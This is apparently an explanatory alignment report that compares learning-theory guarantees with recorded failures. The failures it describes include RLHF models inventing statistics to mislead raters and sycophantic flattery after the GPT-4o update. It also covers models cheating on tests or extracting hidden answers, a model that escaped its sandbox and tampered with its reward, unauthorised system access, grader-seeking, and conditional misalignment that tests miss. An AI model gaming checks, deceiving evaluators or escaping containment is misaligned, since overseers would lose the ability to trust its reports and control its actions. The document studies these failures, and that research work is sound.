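Rare errors and unfamiliar inputs matter less if developers can correct the system before the damage adds up. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) uses this idea to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of making a system robust. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

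Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and acts as an aligned system would from then on. Let ρ be the most that a single output can change this utility, and k the number of steps before the system can learn from what happened. Over T steps, the aim is to lose at most an amount of order ρk√T compared with an aligned system. The argument has three steps:

1. The total loss is the sum over all steps of U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), where y*_t is the aligned output and y_t the actual one. The intermediate terms cancel, because acting well from step t + 1 onwards is worth exactly what U_t already assigns to y_t.
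2. If the training signal at each step is U_t, each term in the sum is a loss that training works to reduce.
3. An online learner with a regret bound of the kind described earlier keeps the sum to order ρk√T. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, then retraining on the new inputs corrects it.

With ρ = 1 and k = 100, ρk√T is 100,000 over a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 0.01 per decision.

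Step 2 needs a good reward signal, and Christiano doesn't expect anyone to compute U_t exactly. If the signal rewards hidden errors, as in the CUDA example, retraining reinforces them. Step 3 also has a gap, because gradient descent has a √T regret bound for convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway. His argument, which is plausible but not a proof, is that an optimiser that fails to find the best network limits aligned and misaligned systems alike.

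The setting is also less safe than its name suggests. It requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process or seize resources quickly. Even then, Christiano warns, things can deteriorate through many small steps, none of which people understand.

When one decision can do lasting harm, the cancellation in step 1 still works, but ρ becomes as large as the total value at stake. If a single output can destroy 10 million units of value, the bound for a million decisions is a trillion units, which is too large to be a useful limit. Step 3 then fails as a safety argument, because retraining improves later decisions but doesn't recover what the harmful one destroyed.

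*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use the argument. An AI agent does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The developer trains the agent through debates between two copies of it, with a simulated human judge, and continues training during use to keep the agent's error rate below ε.

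Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and ε is 0.001, so it makes at most 10 errors on average. If real harm takes at least 1,000 bad actions, its probability is at most 1% by Markov's inequality, even if the errors are coordinated. If one bad action is enough, the inequality gives no useful bound. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case this way. Among other things, they lack a method for showing that training hasn't missed strategies that would have earned a much higher reward.

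### Traps and delegation

In reinforcement learning theory, a trap is a state that causes a loss the learner can never make up. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever. In a second environment, a and b swap roles. The agent has to choose its first action without any information about which environment it is in. If it picks a with probability q, its expected loss over T steps is about (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second. One of these is at least T/2, so regret grows in proportion to T for any algorithm.

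Standard regret bounds exclude this case by assumption. Some require that the agent can always get back to any state. Others assume it is reset after each episode, as in the theorems about learning from comparisons. Still others measure regret only from the state the agent has already reached, so an agent in a trap has no further regret because nothing it could do there would be better. Many algorithms with such guarantees explore at random, and Kosoy points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. In the example, an agent that picks an action at random on 1% of steps has less than a 1% chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 steps.

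Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves. It draws one at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed interval, then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it hasn't discarded implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the advisor decide and learns from what the advisor does.

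This works because of two assumptions about the advisor, which Kosoy calls "sanity". In every state, the advisor takes only actions that do no long-term damage, and it takes a long-term optimal action with at least some minimum probability. An unskilled advisor who chose at random among safe actions would qualify, and the agent could end up doing much better than them. But a driver who makes a fatal mistake once in a million journeys would not qualify. The agent treats anything the advisor might do as safe, so it could make the same mistake regularly.

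The theorem also assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent knows the reward function. With discount factor γ, the average loss is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Lengthening the horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million therefore cuts the bound on average loss by a factor of ten but requires about ten times as many delegations. The worst-case bound also grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, so the horizon must exceed a trillion steps before the bound is informative, even ignoring the other factors. The result shows that a little help can make safe learning possible, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how much help a system would need.

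### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The dangers described so far in this section come from what the learner doesn't know about its environment or its own errors. A system can also learn from a correct reward and still end up pursuing a different objective.

In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as though it had a different reward.

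The agent failed even though the reward was correct. A policy that maximised the reward in every level would have collected the coin wherever it was. But reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the first goal over the second. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not shown whether the developers cared about the colour or the shape.

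More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A PAC guarantee with a tolerance of 5% doesn't require this improvement, because an agent that ran past those coins would lose at most 2% of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

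*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary to select training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. These tend to be levels where the intended goal and its substitute call for different behavior. In a maze game where the cheese is nearly always in one corner, this led agents to pursue the cheese even when only 1% of levels placed it elsewhere. At some proportions of such levels, the adversary's selection worked but agents trained on randomly sampled levels still pursued the wrong goal. However, the adversary cannot select a kind of level that the designers never thought to generate.

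The order of training also affects what an agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each object a single score, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, although the training objective did not require such consistency. Agents often still favoured features of the first goal after training on the second, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

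Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history. A model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also worked for agents trained in two. The experiments used one network design and one kind of maze, with a single training run for most combinations of goals. The results suggest that misgeneralisation has a pattern researchers can study, but that it depends on the network and its training history as well as on the reward.

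### Policies that differ where nobody tested

If two policies act identically on every input that tests can contain and differently on all others, they have the same distribution of test results, so no number of tests can distinguish them. If 1% of the inputs in actual use are of a kind absent from the tests, a policy that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail on 0.1% of familiar inputs and 100% of the others. That is about 1.1% overall, or 110,000 failures in 10 million uses, compared with 10,000 if the failure rate were 0.1% on all inputs.

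Recent experiments show that a language model can behave very differently on test questions and on other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure computer code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On standard test questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When an instruction asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code in training, the rate rose to 22.3%. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also looked aligned on the standard questions but not on prompts with coding cues. These experiments used bad training data, so they are not examples of a correct reward going wrong, but they do show that a test can miss a problem because of a detail of wording or format.

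Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which success in training makes behaviour elsewhere worse. They first taught a small language model to alternate between two policies. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on A then raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered it on B from 40% to zero.

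Training can select a policy that is terrible on inputs outside the training set, because behaviour on those inputs doesn't affect the training reward. In a simple model, a system follows policy i with probability w_i, so its expected training reward is Σ w_i r_i, where r_i is the average reward of policy i on the training inputs. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on the probabilities w_i drives the w_i of every policy with less than the highest r_i towards zero.

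They also labelled questions by year. After training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026, the model answered questions from both years but still refused everything from 2027. This is a problem for the low-stakes argument, which relies on retraining to correct the system as inputs change, because each round fixed only the failures that had already appeared. The researchers had built the model so that none of its policies answered questions from 2027, and the labels were artificial, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Tests can likewise miss failures when a system behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use, whether by accident or because it can tell them apart.

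### What the safeguards assume

One safeguard is a conservative policy, which avoids or declines whatever the data cover poorly, as pessimism does for learned rewards. This safeguard assumes that a harmless option exists and that the system can tell which options are poorly covered. Refusing to answer a question about poetry is harmless, but stopping a car on a motorway can cause a crash. Caution also limits learning. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can abstain but has nobody to ask, and proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than time. Such a learner has no safe way to find out when acting would be better than abstaining.

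Deferring to a person can get around this, provided the person is available in time and knows what to do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends delegation to settings with infinitely many states. It compares the learner with its mentor instead of with the best possible policy, so the mentor need not be perfect, but the learner may inherit the mentor's mistakes. Its intermediate goal is for the total extra risk of catastrophe to shrink towards zero as the planned horizon grows. A small average risk would not be enough, since a system with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one.

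To know when to ask for help, a learner must detect unfamiliar situations. In this method, the learner proposes an action and looks for a similar state in which the mentor took the same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the mentor. The method assumes "local generalisation", which means that what the mentor would do in one state is nearly as safe in any state close to it. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance measure has to treat the two spots as far apart. Plaut and colleagues show that without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with a mentor.

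Checking the proposed action as well as the input is an advantage. In the experiment with labels A and B, a detector that compared only the wording of questions would find them almost identical and raise no alarm. This learner would ask for help before refusing a question if its mentor had answered all similar ones. But the method suits a car with a few possible manoeuvres better than a model that writes text, because the bound on requests for help grows with the number of possible actions. It also grows with the number of steps, T, and the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, n, as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests when n = 1 and about 534,000 when n = 10.

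Worst-case verification proves that a system meets a specification on every input in some set, including inputs nobody tested, so it would rule out rare failures within that set without any sampling. It requires a precise specification, a set that includes every input the system will encounter, and a method that can handle the whole set. Checking every combination of 20 yes-or-no features takes about a million cases, but 100 features take about 10³⁰, so larger systems need proofs that exploit their structure. If the specification concerns what happens in the world, the proof also needs an accurate model of the world. Christiano expects that finding a good specification will be much like finding a good objective, so verification would still leave the problem of saying what people want.

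## Recorded alignment failures set against the theorems

Several failures that AI developers have recorded in real models also stemmed from poor specification of what people want. Comparing each failure with the relevant theorem means asking what signal trained the model, which of the theorem's assumptions failed, and whether more data of the same kind would have helped. The developers usually report only the training signal, so the answers to the other two questions are inferences, some better supported than others.

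### Fresh comparisons against a fixed dataset

The theory handles some problems with reward learning well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters in several ways and counted how many comparisons each needed. Their offline version collected every comparison on responses from the starting model, fitted a reward model and then optimised the policy. An online version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so new comparisons were always between the current policy's responses. The most elaborate version also drew 16 responses to each prompt, used 100 variants of its reward model to predict which response in each pair would win, and requested a comparison of the pair on which the predictions varied most.

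With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this version did as well as the offline version with 200,000. At 30 seconds per comparison, that would save people about 1,500 hours of work. The offline version had an advantage, since the researchers kept whichever of its saved policies did best on a set of test prompts.

Better coverage is a plausible explanation for part of the tenfold gain, as it was for repeated DPO. More comparisons of the old kind helped, but slowly. The tenfold figure also includes the benefit of choosing informative pairs, so fresh data do not account for all of it. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Regret bounds such as Li and Yan's do not cover neural networks trained in this way, so the result is consistent with the theory but does not test any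 particular bound.

The experiment's setup also guaranteed that the theory's most doubtful assumption held. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, made the choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula and then judged the finished policies, so the data reflected exactly the objective the researchers measured. If the simulated rater had preferred flattery, the same algorithm would presumably have learned to flatter with a tenth of the data.

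### Wrong answers that became more convincing

That guarantee does not hold for real raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could check people's judgments against them.

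They tried two reward models for the questions. One was fitted to people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. Each programming problem had 34 tests on average, but the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

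After the model was trained, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which outputs came from the trained model.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
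| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics or picking out passages that seemed to support them. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, although training had not included any of those tests.

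The cause of failure is clearest for the programs because their reward was a fixed rule. The researchers had no reward model to fit, so a shortage of comparisons cannot have caused the failure. A program can pass two simple tests and still be wrong, and scoring more problems by the same rule would not change what the rule rewards.

The questions are less clear-cut, since a fitted reward model also has ordinary errors that a policy can exploit. But people's approval rose along with the reward model's scores, so the policy must have exploited some weakness in human judgement. Training on more verdicts of the same kind would reproduce that weakness more accurately. Giving raters more time might not be enough either, because the people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit.

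When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward was at fault, not the training algorithm. The evidence on how people reacted is weaker for the programs than for the questions, because only ten evaluators judged the programs. Nine of them made more errors after the model was trained, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for the questions).

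### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar gap between approval and quality soon appeared in a public product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

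OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, the company concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish how much weight each signal received.

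A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal and loses to it by 2 points on user ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

Training favours the frank answer as long as w is below one third. If w starts at 0.1, a change that adds 0.15 is harmless, because it raises w only to 0.25. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.4, and training then favours the flattering answer.

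On this account, the failed assumption was that the feedback expresses the true reward. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In the theory's terms, the signal measured an answer's immediate reward and left out its effect on later steps.

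Sample size was very probably not the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a million independent ratings are enough to estimate the share that are thumbs-up to within 0.14 percentage points with 95% confidence. More ratings would also not have corrected for any difference between users who rate answers and users who don't.

The tests before release had the same weakness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, as expected from training on users' ratings. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' reactions. Under Aligned-PAC learning, frankness could have been a separate requirement with its own threshold, so good ratings could not have made up for failing it. OpenAI has moved in that direction by deciding to add tests for flattery to its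 release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

### A reward that spread to other prompts

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless failure unusually well. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Much of this came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere.

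OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as training made the words more common in those answers, they also became more common, by nearly the same proportion, in answers without the instructions.

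Two assumptions seem to have failed here. The reward overrated a superficial feature on the prompts where OpenAI used it, and a guarantee for those prompts does not extend to others. The habit spread because neural networks use the same parameters for every prompt. If the policy had used a separate rule for each kind of prompt, the habit would have stayed where training rewarded it. Sharing parameters also lets a network learn from a limited number of examples, so developers can hardly give it up.

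Scoring more answers in the nerdy style would only have strengthened the habit. Comparing answers to ordinary prompts might have countered it, because raters could have marked down out-of-place metaphors.

The habit also entered later training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, the model's outputs mention goblins more often, and developers use some of those outputs as examples for further training. Data collected this way are not an independent sample of good answers. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality. The low-stakes argument allows for such a delay if little harm can happen in the meantime, and the goblin mentions did little harm.

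### Tests that a model can cheat

Delays matter more when models act on computer systems. Training for software tasks often bases the reward on automated tests, so developers don't need human comparisons. The tests then replace the learned reward, and they can be wrong about which attempts succeeded.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes the tests once in 100,000 tries, while one try in 1,000 passes by cheating. About 99% of the passes then come from cheating, and the reward reinforces them just as it would honest solutions. Cheating accounts for only 0.2% of passes on an easier task that honest attempts pass half the time, but for all of them on a broken task that nobody could pass honestly. Running the same tasks more often doesn't improve these proportions.

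Faulty training tasks are common enough to matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat.

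A fault rate of that size can let a model's score rise while it solves fewer tasks. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60% of tasks of every kind, and 10% of tasks allow cheating. If it cheats wherever it can, its score rises from 60% to 64%, but the share of tasks it really solves falls to 54%.

To find out what happens without such repairs, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model broke out of the isolated sandbox meant to contain it and attacked simulated infrastructure inside and outside the company. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

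That comparison is fairly strong evidence that the hackable environments caused the change. It does not show how often ordinary training has this effect, because Anthropic chose the environments for their faults. The theorems are of little help with the damage that appeared in tasks outside those environments.

The link to real incidents is less certain. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic hypothesises that faults in training contributed, but it does not believe that cheating in training was the only cause. It also blames the evaluations, in which the models were told that they had no internet access when they did.

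Developers have mostly responded by repairing the tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the training report for Xiaomi's language model of the same name, describes agents that were supposed to repair software but looked up the published fix instead. The developers added examples of such cases to an earlier stage of training and removed leaked solutions from the environments. They then had a separate agent search for ways to cheat. It found many that had never come up in training, and the developers repeated the process until it found no more. This is a better check than waiting for exploits to appear, but it covers only exploits that the agent can find.

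The evidence on teaching models better values is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that training the character of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, did not prevent it from learning to cheat in hackable coding environments, whether the training was based on rules or on values. The researchers measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution cannot pass. However, Anthropic found evidence that training environments designed for alignment can substantially reduce cheating.

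Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

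| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals but could not show which row is right. METR's report doesn't describe how OpenAI rewarded the model in training. Faulty tests are a plausible cause of the cheating, but the evaluation doesn't establish this.

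### Models that follow the grader

A model may also come to pursue the grade itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of an OpenAI model from late in training that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To measure this tendency, they train two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders prefer a certain feature, for example a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another party, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

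share of outputs with the feature when the grader prefers it − share when the other party prefers it

If the copies use the feature in 90% and 20% of their programs, the gap is 70 points. A model that sided with the user would have a negative gap. The test compares two copies because a single copy might use the feature only because the documents had made it more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. In a test where completing a task required breaking a promise to a supervisor, the late version's honesty depended far more on the grader's supposed wishes than the early version's did.

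The measure also gave sensible results on models whose training the researchers knew about. The gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat, compared with 33 for the original model. It rose much less for a second model that had learned a weaker tendency to cheat.

This failure resembles the CoinRun agent's. A policy that pursues the developers' goals and a policy that pursues a high grade earn the same reward on any task the grader scores as the developers would. In this run, the gap grew with more training of the same kind. Tasks that the grader scores differently from the developers would separate the two policies, but only if the reward on those tasks didn't come from the faulty grader. Højmark and colleagues also warn that penalising bad behaviour may just teach a model what the grader rewards.

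This evidence comes from a single run, and the main measurements concern coding style. Other models show signs of something related. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They point out that being aware of a grader is not the same as working for its approval.

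### Which failures the theorems cover

The table sorts failures by what the theorems guarantee about them. A failure counts as "ruled out" if its probability, or the loss it causes, can be made as small as desired under the stated assumptions. Placing the recorded cases requires interpretation, and some could go in more than one row. None fits the two rows marked "limited", because those guarantees require someone to know the coverage or the share of faulty feedback in advance. Anthropic needed a month-long review to learn how many of its environments had faults, and its human reviewers still wrongly dismissed some of the warnings.

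| Failure | What the theorems promise | Assumption that matters most | Recorded case | Would more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Ruled out | Independent data from the situations of use, with the right behavioural model | None of these | Yes |
| Random label noise | Ruled out | Errors do not depend on what the answers contain | None of these | Yes, but noise raises the number needed |
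| Unpenalised guesses about uncovered options | Ruled out | Pessimism and data that cover a good policy, or fresh comparisons | Offline training in Asghari and colleagues | Slowly, and fresh comparisons help more |
| Shift to new situations | Loss limited | Known coverage of those situations | None of these | Yes, but poor coverage raises the number needed |
| Corrupted feedback | Loss limited | A known limit on the corruption | None of these | Only down to that limit |
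| An objective that the data do not express | Not covered | The feedback reflects the true reward | Wen and colleagues, the GPT-4o update, hackable coding tasks | No |
| A reward that changes behaviour on other prompts | Not covered | Training prompts represent all the prompts in use | Goblins in ChatGPT | No |
| A policy that pursues something else | Not covered | Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations | The o3 versions in Højmark and colleagues | No |
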